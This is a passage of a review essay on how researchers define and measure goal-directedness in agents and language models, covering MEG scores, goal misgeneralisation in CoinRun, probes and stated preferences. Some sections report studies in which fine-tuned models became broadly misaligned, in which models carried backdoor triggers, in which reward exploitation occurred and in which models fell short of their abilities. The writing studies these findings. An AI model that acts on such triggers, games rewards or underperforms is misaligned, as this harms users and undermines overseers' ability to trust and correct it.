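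The score also depends on context, in the sense of the range of situations the system gets into. Suppose two mice want the same thing and follow the same rule everywhere except at the entrance to a maze, where one takes a passage with cheese and the other takes an empty one. The first can build up a high score over many moves, while the second scores 0 for all its later moves.

One of their theorems helps determine whether a thermostat's goal concerns the room or the sensor. If a system's decisions are connected to a target only through some intermediate variable, the system scores at least as high for that variable as for the target. Ordinarily, the thermostat's switch affects the next sensor reading only by warming the room, so if the sensor has no lasting error of its own, the thermostat scores at least as high for the room's temperature as for the reading. If the sensor is on a cold window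 sill, the draught affects both the reading that operates the switch and the next reading, so the theorem no longer applies and the thermostat may score higher for the reading.

### Changing what actions do

A MEG score describes behaviour in one environment, although calculating it requires trying out other policies there. *Discovering Agents* instead relies on experiments that change how the environment works. It distinguishes ordinary variables, such as the mouse's move, from mechanisms, which are the rules for how each variable responds to others. An experimenter might change the maze so that moving left takes the mouse right, then see whether the mouse changes its rule for choosing a direction.

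The paper provides three algorithms. The first uses the results of such experiments to graph what influences what, including influences among mechanisms. The second uses this graph to identify decisions and the utilities they serve. The third starts with a proposed description in terms of agents and derives what the graph should look like. Someone who thinks a system contains an agent can therefore make a prediction that experiments could refute.

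The answer depends on which variables people include. *Discovering Agents* acknowledges this in a sentence that Abel and colleagues quote to argue that agency is not a fixed property. MacDermott and colleagues add the limitations that people have to label the mechanisms by hand and that the result is only ever yes or no. But once two experimenters agree on the variables and labels, neither can change the result by preferring a different explanation of the mouse's behavior.

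The definitions in these papers can also conflict. *Agents and Devices* mentions the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go well even without searching ahead. Describing the network mechanically takes a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is a very short description, which is a strong reason to treat it as an agent. Under the definition in *Discovering Agents*, however, a frozen policy is generally not an agent. The two papers can agree on everything the network does and still disagree about whether having a goal requires adapting when the rules change.

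### Consistent interpretations

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether an observer who knows a system's internal workings can consistently interpret them as beliefs and goals. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent receives clues about the state of the world but can't see it directly. An interpretation treats each of the system's internal states as a set of probabilistic beliefs about this hidden state.

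The interpretation has to pass two tests. When the machine receives a clue, its next internal state must represent the beliefs that Bayes' rule requires. Its output must also be the best action given those beliefs and the rewards in the decision problem. One example is a machine whose internal state is a single number between 0 and 1. It gives one output if the number is below 0.1188 and another otherwise. An observer can treat the number as the machine's confidence that the hidden state is of a certain kind, because the number changes exactly as Bayes' rule would change that confidence.

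These tests exclude many interpretations, but they don't require the hidden state or the rewards to exist. The beliefs only have to be consistent, so the machine's real surroundings make no difference. An interpretation can even treat a machine with no outputs as influencing its imagined world. Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a system paired with a decision problem, so the interpretation is part of the agent. Their definition couldn't settle whether Oscar wants H₂O or XYZ, since that depends on which planet he lives on.

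McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, show that consistency requires little if the observer considers only behaviour. They imagine an environment with a success signal that the system cannot see, and call a policy optimal if it maximises the probability of succeeding at least once. The environment represents what the system supposedly believes and wants, so it doesn't have to be the real one.

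They prove that a policy is the only optimal one for some such environment exactly when it is deterministic. A random policy is a mixture of deterministic policies that would do just as well, so it cannot be the only optimal one. For any deterministic policy, they can construct an environment that works like the utility function over complete histories, in which the first departure from the policy makes success impossible. For example, a thermostat that is stuck on is uniquely optimal in an environment where switching off even once makes success impossible.

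The result changes if the observer assumes the system has limited abilities. McGregor and colleagues use a version of the absent-minded driver puzzle. In a simple form, the driver needs the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always exits, he leaves too early, and if he never exits, he misses both. Tossing a coin at each exit gives him a one in four chance of success, which is the best he can do. A random policy can therefore be the only optimal one among policies that need no memory.

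Their framework also allows different accounts of the same system's beliefs. Suppose a robot has a 90 per cent chance of having already succeeded, in which case it is now in room X. Otherwise it is in room Y, where pressing button B brings success. The robot can't tell the rooms apart, and a second success is worth nothing, so it presses B. An observer could say either that the robot thinks it is probably in X but has nothing left to gain there, or that it is certain it is in Y. Both accounts fit what it does from then on.

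McGregor and colleagues call their theorem a "no-go" result and a challenge to tests like the one in *Agents and Devices*. In a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they question whether anyone can, in principle, distinguish agents from other systems. Their theorem shows that a test fails if it checks only whether some goal makes the behaviour optimal. But *Agents and Devices* also considers how well a limited or weighted list of goals predicts the behaviour. The imaginary house scores poorly on that test because describing the house requires a complete description of the thermostat's behaviour. McGregor and colleagues concede that they cannot yet say which interpretations are better, and they suspect that interpretations like this one are rarely, if ever, useful.

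### The argument that agency depends on a frame

Abel and colleagues conclude from results like these that nobody can measure a system's agency without first choosing a frame. They define an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each of these four conditions requires a separate choice.

Their first claim is that nearly all agents have several plausible boundaries, and that important facts about an agent can depend on which boundary is chosen. They rely on Jiang (2019), *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*. Engineers often process a robot's camera images before a learning program uses them. Suppose this processing turns two images, one taken near the charger and one far from it, into the same message, "charger ahead". If the processing is part of the environment,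 the agent receives only the message, which has a single value. If it is part of the agent, the two images can have different values. Jiang points out that the same mathematical analysis may give different guarantees about how well the program learns, depending on where the boundary is drawn, even though the equipment is the same.

The second claim is about the source of action. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it doesn't seem to be acting, while a bird flapping its wings does. *Discovering Agents* offers a method for telling these cases apart, but Abel and colleagues claim that in some cases the method finds an agent with one plausible set of variables and not with another.

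Third, they argue that people can attribute a goal to anything with outputs, even a rock, whose goal might be to roll downhill or to convince everyone that it is a rock. They also cite Ng and Russell's finding that a reward of zero fits every policy. An observer needs a further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness for prediction, to separate meaningful goals from these, and they say that the choice of principle is arbitrary.

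Last, Abel and colleagues claim that whether a system adapts depends on which changes count. A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, so it is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the policy itself has to change. Since agency requires all four conditions, they conclude that agency also depends on a frame.

### Whether the choice is arbitrary

The weak step in this argument is inferring that a choice is arbitrary from the fact that one is needed. "Arbitrary" could mean that the system alone doesn't determine the choice, or that no choice is better than any other. The examples support the first meaning. The claims about boundaries and variables refer to "plausible" choices, which implies that others are implausible, such as drawing a boundary around a thermostat and an unrelated animal.

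Several plausible boundaries may also lead to the same goal. The thermostat keeps the room at 20 degrees whether or not its boundary includes the heater. Jiang reaches a similar result for Fitted Q-Iteration, a standard learning method. The assumptions and guarantees of Jiang's analysis stay the same wherever the boundary lies, even though the values depend on it.

In physics, a train's speed depends on the reference frame, but there are rules for converting between frames, and observers in all frames agree about whether two trains collide. Abel and colleagues have no such conversion rules for agency. They say that their argument is purely philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition of frames and a formal proof to future work. Without that work, it is too early to say which facts about goals would be the same in every frame.

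The third claim matters most for goals, but it makes the possible goals seem more equal than they are. A reward of zero predicts nothing about a thermostat's behavior, so it is a much weaker candidate than the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees. Experiments can exclude other candidates, as Amin and colleagues show for an agent with a fixed reward. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power could provide a way to choose between frames, in which case the choice wouldn't be arbitrary. They say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, but that isn't evidence that all such principles are equally good.

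Abel and colleagues could reply that preferring predictive power is itself a choice, since an engineer repairing a thermostat may care more about what its designer intended than about the shortest prediction of its behaviour. But people always have to decide what to measure before they measure it. In the dispute about adaptation, an observer who counts any change in output and one who counts only learning can agree about everything the thermostat does and still reach different answers, because they are asking different questions. The case for arbitrariness would be stronger if two frames answered the same question equally well but attributed conflicting goals. Abel and colleagues don't show that such cases are common.

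Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself". But this consequence doesn't show that the view is wrong, and Abel and colleagues would presumably accept much of it.

Kagan and colleagues instead classify systems by how they process information. Class I systems react to inputs without memory, class II systems have memory but follow fixed rules, and class III systems change their own rules as a result of their past actions. Kagan and colleagues propose that only class III systems can be agents, though belonging to that class isn't enough.

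This classification may be useful, but it also depends on how people describe a system. A learning program changes its rule for choosing moves, which puts it in class III. But an observer can also describe it as applying one fixed rule, its learning algorithm, to a memory of everything it has learned, which fits class II. Thermostats are also hard to classify. Kagan and colleagues put "classical on/off thermostats" in class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" in class II, although engineers use "bang-bang" to mean on/off control. By the latter, they may mean a thermostat that turns on at 19 degrees and off at 21, which needs a little memory between those temperatures.

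### Goals in the eye of the beholder

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think a score like MEG shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Several of their arguments use the mouse as an example, and these arguments support different conclusions.

In a maze without cheese, a mouse that wants cheese and one that doesn't both score 0. Rajcic and Søgaard also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so a mouse trying to reach it is indistinguishable from one moving at random. Behaviour in one maze therefore can't always show whether a mouse has a goal, but this isn't evidence that the answer depends on who is looking, because an experimenter could put the mouse in another maze.

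Their argument about granularity, or how finely to describe a goal, is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, the protein in it, or an end to its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or only to claim it for later. For any description of a goal, someone can add another condition and ask whether the mouse wants that too.

Experiments can settle some of these questions. If somebody replaces the cheese with another piece and the mouse still runs to it, the mouse didn't want only the first piece. MEG scores can also be higher for a narrower goal than for a wider one. MacDermott and colleagues tested this on a small grid with a cliff and a goal region of one to four squares. As the region grew, the score of the optimal policy for the actual reward fell, because hitting a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. When they instead searched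 for the utility function that best predicted the policy, the score stayed high, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed towards those squares alone.

That result partly supports Rajcic and Søgaard, because the narrower goal can score higher than the reward for which the policy was optimal. However, the two goals predict different behaviour if someone blocks the nearest squares, so the experimenters could learn more by blocking them. No experiment can check every condition that someone might add to a goal, and for some conditions there may be no fact about whether the goal includes them. Like the agent that has never encountered a carbon-13 diamond, a mouse that has never encountered buffalo cheese may neither want it nor not want it, in which case its goal would be incomplete for every observer.

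Their example with two mice concerns the observer's model. The mice choose their moves at the same time, and each takes the other's choice into account. The usual diagram for a single agent can't represent this because the influences form a loop. If the mice are competing and one moves away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. The other mouse has to consider what its rival thinks, including what the rival thinks about it. Game theory can handle such cases, but the calculations soon become too large and require further assumptions about the mice.

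Here the relevant context is another agent. If a score ignored the rival, an agent that was bluffing could appear uninterested in cheese. But a calculation can be difficult and still have a correct answer, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves warn against treating a failure to measure something as evidence that it is absent.

Rajcic and Søgaard also criticise attempts to find goals inside a system. Different mechanisms can serve the same goal, which they illustrate with an experiment on small neural networks. They also argue that a goal may not be wholly inside the system. They imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. Similarly, an astronomer might tell an astronaut heading for the Evening Star that she is on her way to Venus. They conclude that the environment partly defines an agent's goal.

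This is the conclusion Putnam and Burge drew from their thought experiments. It supports context-dependence but not the claim in the paper's title. If the mouse's history with cheese determines what it is searching for, then its goal is the same for every beholder. An observer who examines only the mouse's brain may miss the goal, but she can correct the mistake by finding out where the mouse learned to search.

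Rajcic and Søgaard recommend studying how AI systems' behaviour develops in realistic simulations, without first attributing goals to them. This avoids having to choose a candidate goal, but it leaves the problem Shah raised about the intentional stance, because someone must still explain why behaviour in the simulation should continue outside it. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge a related problem, that future uses of AI systems may differ from the simulated ones.

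In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) briefly defends formal measures against the charge that attributing a goal is only interpretation. He says the measures make the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate goals. He also accepts that a high score shows only that behaviour fits the pursuit of some goal, not that the goal is the agent's own. Rajcic and Søgaard could agree with most of this, since they allow that such measures are useful if people state their assumptions.

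A score depends on the candidate goal being tested, but it isn't subjective. Two people who test the mouse against the same utility function in the same maze will both get 0.37. If one tests for cheese and the other for yellow things, and the cheese is the only yellow thing in the maze, they will also both get 0.37. To find out which goal predicts the mouse's behavior better, they would need to put white cheese on one side and a yellow toy on the other.

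## Experiments on trained networks and language-model agents

In a software maze, it is easy to put white cheese on one side and a yellow toy on the other. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports several experiments of this kind on neural networks that had learned to play simple video games. In the best known, CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10 and is the only source of reward.

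Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the far right of the level, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. If the agent had got stuck or died, they would have called it a failure of capability.

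A success rate can make the problem hard to see. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent with the same kind of training collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while a baseline agent collected it in 55.50 per cent because the coin is often on the agent's route. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive, and it did run straight past coins.

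### What the agent was after during training

The goals "get the coin", "get to the wall" and "go right" all fit everything the agent did in training. Langosco and colleagues distinguished the last two by letting the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. The agent reached this wall 114 times and kept going right every time.

The training levels couldn't distinguish between the three, but by the end of training the network's weights already determined what the agent would do at a permeable wall. The agent therefore had a definite policy for many more situations than it had encountered, and "go right" describes that policy better than "get the coin" does. Its case differs from that of an agent that has never encountered a carbon-13 diamond and has no settled way of extending its values to one.

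Whether "go right" counts as a goal depends on the definition of a goal. Langosco and colleagues used the test from *Agents and Devices* to estimate the probability that each of two programs on a small grid was an agent. The test gave 0.9999 for a program that always went to the place where its target used to be, and about 0.07 for one that had memorised a single route and got lost when it started somewhere else. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

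The CoinRun agent apparently had the same tendency to go right on every level, so it is a mistake to conclude from the results, as some people do, that an agent's goal changes with its surroundings. The range of situations determined whether an observer could discover that tendency and whether training could correct it.

The agent had two parts, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated how much reward was still to come. Training used the critic's estimates to improve the actor. These estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. When the wall was permeable, the estimate peaked just before the agent reached it. Someone who found these estimates inside the network and took them for the agent's goal would have wrongly predicted that it would stop at the wall.

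In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. Over 102 trials, the agent went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. They count this as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent was meant to collect lines. Training had rewarded reaching something that was both yellow and a line, so the rewards alone don't make choosing the gem a mistake. It is a mistake only relative to what the designers wanted, which was never in the network or its rewards.

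### More varied training

Training CoinRun agents in more situations helps them learn to go for the coin. They became much better at it when just 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level would go for coins anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then repeated the training with the cheese placed anywhere in a larger and larger region around that corner. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer reliably there during training. Training can therefore produce a tendency that fits the rewards imperfectly, even when another goal fits them perfectly, perhaps because the tendency is easier to learn.

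*CoinRun* describes a different remedy, an algorithm called ACE that kept learning on levels with moved coins, without any information about reward on those levels. The resulting agent reportedly went for the coin. An agent can learn from levels without rewards that the coin and the end of the level are separate, but not which of them earned the reward. Something in the algorithm or in its developers' choices must therefore have favoured the coin, much as de Blanc's translation rule favours one way of carrying an old goal into a new model.

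### A language model and a useless key

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to open chests, each of which used up a key. Only the chests gave a reward, and keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although it could use only half. Sometimes it tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was already carrying.

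Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a weaker attraction to keys in a language model, which had presumably learned about keys from text. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, they gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When there was no door, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key.

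In a third grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, and the model took the one with a useless key on it 67 per cent of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of these runs, compared with 75.5 per cent without the key. With about a hundred runs of each kind, a difference that small could easily be chance, so the evidence that the key attracted the model is stronger than the evidence that it lowered the model's success rate.

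Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in its instructions. An observer could say that the model has two goals, or one goal and a bias. These are two ways of dividing the same policy into a reward and a planner, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that observing behaviour alone isn't enough to choose between such divisions.

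In the same study, Arghal and colleagues also reflected the grids, rotated them, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to how well the model did, so in this respect its behaviour did not depend on its surroundings. An agent that only tried to move right would have failed when the goal was on the left.

### The same behaviour under another description

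With language models, experimenters can also keep the behaviour in the training data the same and change only the accompanying description of the situation. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answers to a set of maths questions in Spanish and in all capitals. After fine-tuning (further training) on these answers, GPT-4.1 also answered unrelated questions in all-capitals Spanish.

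They then repeated the training on the same answers, but put an instruction in front of every example and left it out when they tested the model. When the instruction was "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English, though often still in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish but not in capitals.

In a second experiment, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. The ordinary fine-tuned model answered in Spanish about 60 per cent of the time and in French about 40 per cent. When the instruction about Spanish came before the Spanish half of the data, the model reliably answered in French in the test.

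Tan and colleagues explain this by noting that fine-tuning makes the answers in the data more probable, so it changes the model less if those answers were already probable. Suppose a model's brevity is normally 2 on a scale of 10, but 8 when somebody tells it to be brief, and the training answers have a brevity of 8. Without the instruction, training has to raise the model's brevity by 6, and the change carries over to other conversations. With the instruction, brevity is already 8, so training doesn't have to raise it. If the instruction instead raised brevity to 9, training should make the model less brief.

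Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Wichers and colleagues, tested an account of this kind with training answers that were both playful and brief. When instructed to be brief during training, the model became almost as playful as it would have with ordinary training, but learned almost none of the brevity. In one case, an instruction produced more of a trait than the training answers contained, so the account predicted that training would reduce the trait.

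The method matters more when the unwanted trait is dangerous. Earlier research found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may start to behave badly in general, such as by promoting anti-human views. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each training example, and the model still learned to write insecure code but mostly did not become misaligned elsewhere. Fine-tuning a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, can also cause emergent misalignment. The same sentence worked there too, even though the tastes are not evil.

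The instruction's effect depends on its meaning. One instruction that prevented emergent misalignment mentioned that the assistant's code often had a subtle error. A placebo with very similar wording did not mention the error, and it did not prevent emergent misalignment.

In a further experiment, the effect depended on what the model had already learned. Tan and colleagues taught a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer in Spanish when its instructions were "You are Bob" and in capitals when they were "You are Alice". They then fine-tuned it on capitalised Spanish answers. "You are Bob" now worked about as well as an explicit instruction about Spanish, which it had not done before the model learned about Bob. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals. The context in this experiment therefore includes the model's learned associations as well as the prompt.

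### Whether the description changes the goal

These results are good evidence that the behaviour in the training data does not by itself determine how a model will behave later. They are weaker evidence about goals, because speaking Spanish is a habit. One could describe the model as having the same goal of following its instructions throughout, speaking Spanish when told to and English otherwise.

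Tan and colleagues found that other prompts could still bring out the unwanted traits in inoculated models fairly easily. A sentence about the security of the code it writes could make an inoculated model broadly misaligned again, although the sentence didn't ask for misalignment and had not appeared in training. A model that only followed instructions wouldn't do this. The inoculated model seems to have learned to be misaligned in a certain kind of situation, and to recognise that situation by cues that nobody chose.

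Backdoor experiments support this interpretation. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code with a special marker in the user's request and 6,000 examples of secure code without the marker. The model became misaligned only when the marker was present. An instruction saying that the model was evil whenever a request contained "an unusual token" prevented most of this misalignment, even though it didn't specify the marker. An instruction saying only that the model was evil was much less effective.

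These results don't make the model's goals depend on the observer. Two laboratories that fine-tune a model with and without the sentence about Spanish should both find the difference, however they describe it. The results come from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates given answers. Tan and colleagues don't know how far the results apply to reinforcement learning, but they cite a study by Ariana Azarbal and others in which a similar method reduced the exploitation of flawed rewards.

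### A classifier for goal-directedness

If two models behave alike in every test so far, their insides may still differ. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to detect goal-directedness there by comparing ways of producing a policy. One way is to choose a policy at random. Another is to choose a reward function at random and then find a policy that is nearly optimal for it. They define the goal-directedness of a policy π as

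G(π) = P(π | reward chosen first) / P(π | policy chosen at random).

Calculating G directly is impractical, so they produce equal numbers of policies in both ways and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from a reward, G is p/(1 − p), so a policy with p = 0.8 has a G of 4.

This worked reasonably well in random environments with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was how often the policy stayed in the same state, since policies that came from rewards did this less often. A variant of the definition compares ordinary rewards with sparse ones, which are close to zero almost everywhere. An agent with sparse rewards has to plan further ahead, so Xu and Rivera consider it more goal-directed.

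They then looked for an equivalent in a language model, LLaMA-2-7B. They fine-tuned one copy on maths problems with feedback on every token (a piece of a word), and another with feedback on one random token in each text. A classifier learned to distinguish the copies by their activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes its input. When tested on models fine-tuned on a different set of maths problems, with feedback on one token, ten tokens or all of them, the classifier correctly ranked the three by how much feedback they had received.

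The classifier clearly detected something about how the models were trained, but it was probably not goal-directedness. Both copies learned to imitate correct answers to maths problems, and neither had to plan a route to a distant reward. Feedback on a single token also gives a model much less to learn from, so the classifier may have detected how much the model had changed. Xu and Rivera admit that they have no independent way of knowing which systems are goal-directed, so they have no firm way to check.

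In one check, they took policies for a game in which a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger, and changed 70 or 80 moves so that the taxi got stuck in loops. Another set of their classifiers rated these policies about as goal-directed as the originals. They took this as evidence that the classifiers weren't generalising properly, although they also questioned the definition of incoherence behind the test.

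### A probe that found nothing

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goals aren't directly encoded in networks. To support this, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Each task was to separate two clouds of points, whose positions and spreads differed between the tasks. They then trained a second program, called a probe, to predict from a network's raw weights which task the network had learned. Both linear and more flexible probes did no better than chance.

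They suggest that the same goal can be realised in so many ways that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable. But a probe can fail even when the weights completely determine the task. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and the result by another, then answers "yes" if the final number is positive. Task A is to say "yes" to positive inputs, and task B is to say "yes" to negative ones.

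| First weight | Second weight | Product | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | A |
| −2 | −3 | 6 | A |
| 2 | −3 | −6 | B |
| −2 | 3 | −6 | B |

Each weight is positive half the time in both tasks, so a single weight can't be used to identify the task. A linear probe adds up the weights in some proportion and applies a cutoff, and no choice of proportions and cutoff separates the A rows from the B rows. The product of the weights separates them perfectly. A flexible probe could learn to multiply the weights, but that gets harder as the number of weights grows, and 1,000 networks may not be enough examples. Anyone can identify the task by giving the network the number 1 and looking at its answer.

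Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the failure might be due to the kind of probe they used, but they think that getting the same result from linear and flexible probes points to a deeper reason. A more likely reason is that goals are hard to detect from raw weights. The same dividing line may also have worked for both of their tasks, in which case some networks may have learned something that fitted either task, as the CoinRun agent did, leaving less for a probe to find. Their result is evidence against training one detector on some networks and successfully applying it to others with different internal arrangements, which Xu and Rivera would need to do. It doesn't show that an individual network has no goal encoded in it.

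### Maps and plans in a language model

Arghal and colleagues also looked for information about goals in the activations of GPT-OSS-20B as it worked on the grids. They trained a probe to predict, from some of the model's activations and a square's coordinates, whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. By applying the probe to every square, they could draw the map that the activations seemed to contain.

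A flexible probe was right about roughly 70 to 75 per cent of squares, while a linear probe was right about only 39 per cent on grids where the flexible probe did best. The maps were blurred, in that the flexible probe nearly always marked the goal's true square as a goal but also marked several neighbouring squares. Its best guess was on average less than two steps from the goal, even on grids 15 squares wide, but the maps showed walls less clearly.

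These maps may explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map, so the model may have been moving sensibly toward where it represented the goal.

That figure has to be compared with chance. Often two of the four directions lead towards a goal, so a map with random errors would also make many wrong moves look right. Overall, the decoded maps predicted the model's moves less well than the real grids did, though one would expect the opposite if the maps accurately recorded what the model believed. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to reducing a blurred map to a single best guess, and the fit improved when they allowed several candidate positions. But this also makes it easier for a move to count as right.

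They also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves at once from its activations. The best decoder got the next move right 41.5 per cent of the time before the model reasoned in words about what to do, and 66.5 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Using activations from before the reasoning, it got five moves in a row right 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about once in a thousand attempts for guessing. The model therefore has some information about its route in advance, but the decoder could not recover a detailed plan.

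The most serious gap is in the evidence that the decoded map causes the model's moves. Arghal and colleagues took activations from a run with the agent or the goal in a different place and copied them into the current run. Copying them in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had worked, had no effect on the model's moves. The moves changed only when they copied activations in every layer at once, and only at the squares of the text map or just before the model's answer. The decoded map may be accurate without affecting what the model does.

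Even a map that controlled the model's moves wouldn't by itself be a goal, because a model instructed to avoid the goal square would also need to represent that square's location. Researchers could run the model twice on the same grid, first with instructions to reach the square and then with instructions to avoid it, and look for differences inside the model.

### Ability and effort

Mistakes on a grid may come from a false belief, a lack of skill or a lack of effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to isolate the last of these. They object that measures such as MacDermott and colleagues' treat a system that can't do a task like one that isn't trying. Their own measure is

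goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

Suppose random choices build towers with an average height of 15 cm, and a model could average 18 cm if it used all its abilities. If its towers average 17 cm, it scores 2/3. A clumsier model that could average only 16 cm, and does, scores 1.

Everitt and colleagues estimate what a model could do by splitting a task into parts and testing each part separately. One task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. The model can measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement has a typical error of 10 per cent. If two blocks are 8 and 8.5 cm high, measuring each once gives the wrong order about a third of the time. Averaging nine measurements of each reduces that to about a tenth of the time.

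Experimenters tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Every model took more measurements when its only task was to estimate a block's height than when the estimate was a step towards building something. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Its tower was not the best it could have built. Conversation length did not explain most of the shortfall in the Gemini models, although longer conversations make some models perform worse. The Gemini models generally did better when the experimenters led them through the same steps in one conversation.

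Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with the encouragement, it did far worse than its abilities allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order on each of the four main tasks, so Everitt and colleagues think goal-directedness is partly a property of the model. But all the tasks involved stacking blocks, so this is limited evidence that goal-directedness is stable across different kinds of tasks.

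A low score may reflect a lack of effort or effort towards something else. For example, companies may train models to keep their answers short or finish promptly, and such a model could neglect its measurements because it is pursuing brevity very effectively. Everitt and colleagues make this point and say that they measure only the pursuit of the goal in the prompt.

The score also depends on how the evaluator divides the task. A model may get full marks under one division but not another, because some divisions don't test an ability that the model is failing to use. Evaluators can choose the division, but they can also compare results across divisions. If one division shows that the model has an ability it didn't use, a full score under another doesn't refute that finding.

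### What finding a goal inside a model would settle

If researchers found a pattern in the CoinRun agent's activations that corresponded to where it was heading, and the agent went somewhere else whenever they altered the pattern, they would have much stronger evidence than a probe alone provides. The result would show that the agent doesn't just have a long list of separate responses. It would also help with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. If one part of the network represents a destination and another finds a route to it, the division between goal and planner exists in the network and isn't only the observer's. Nothing inside the network would support the reversed interpretation, in which the agent is trying to avoid its destination.

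Researchers would still need to interpret the pattern. If they had studied it only on training levels, they might label it "coin", but "wall" and "far right" would fit equally well. Moving the coin would decide between these labels, but it wouldn't distinguish two things that affect the network in exactly the same way, as H₂O and XYZ affected Oscar. If the pattern is about one of them and not the other, the reason must lie in the network's surroundings or history.

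Researchers might also find more than one candidate for the agent's goal. In the CoinRun agent, the critic assigned high value to the wall, while the actor ran through it. To predict what the finished network will do on the next level, researchers should look at the actor, because the critic no longer affects behavior. But if training continues, the critic's estimates will keep changing the actor, so researchers who count the training process as part of the agent have good reason to study both.

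## Language models questioned about preferences and observed in use

Researchers can ask a language model what it wants, which they could not do with the CoinRun agent, and they can repeat the question thousands of times. They can also observe what models do when people use them. With either method, researchers have to decide whose preferences the words express, because the same model can answer as an assistant, a senator or a pirate.

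### Coherent answers to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested whether language models' stated preferences fit a utility function. They compiled 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed these in pairs to 23 models and asked which state of the world each model preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. For each pair, they asked repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and combined the answers into a probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other.

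They then looked for utilities that would explain these probabilities. Their statistical model treats the utility of each outcome as a quantity that varies from one answer to the next, with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of preferring x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are ½, the model should prefer x about 84 per cent of the time.

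Utilities of this kind explained the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences among any three outcomes a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. In the largest models, the probability was below 1 per cent.

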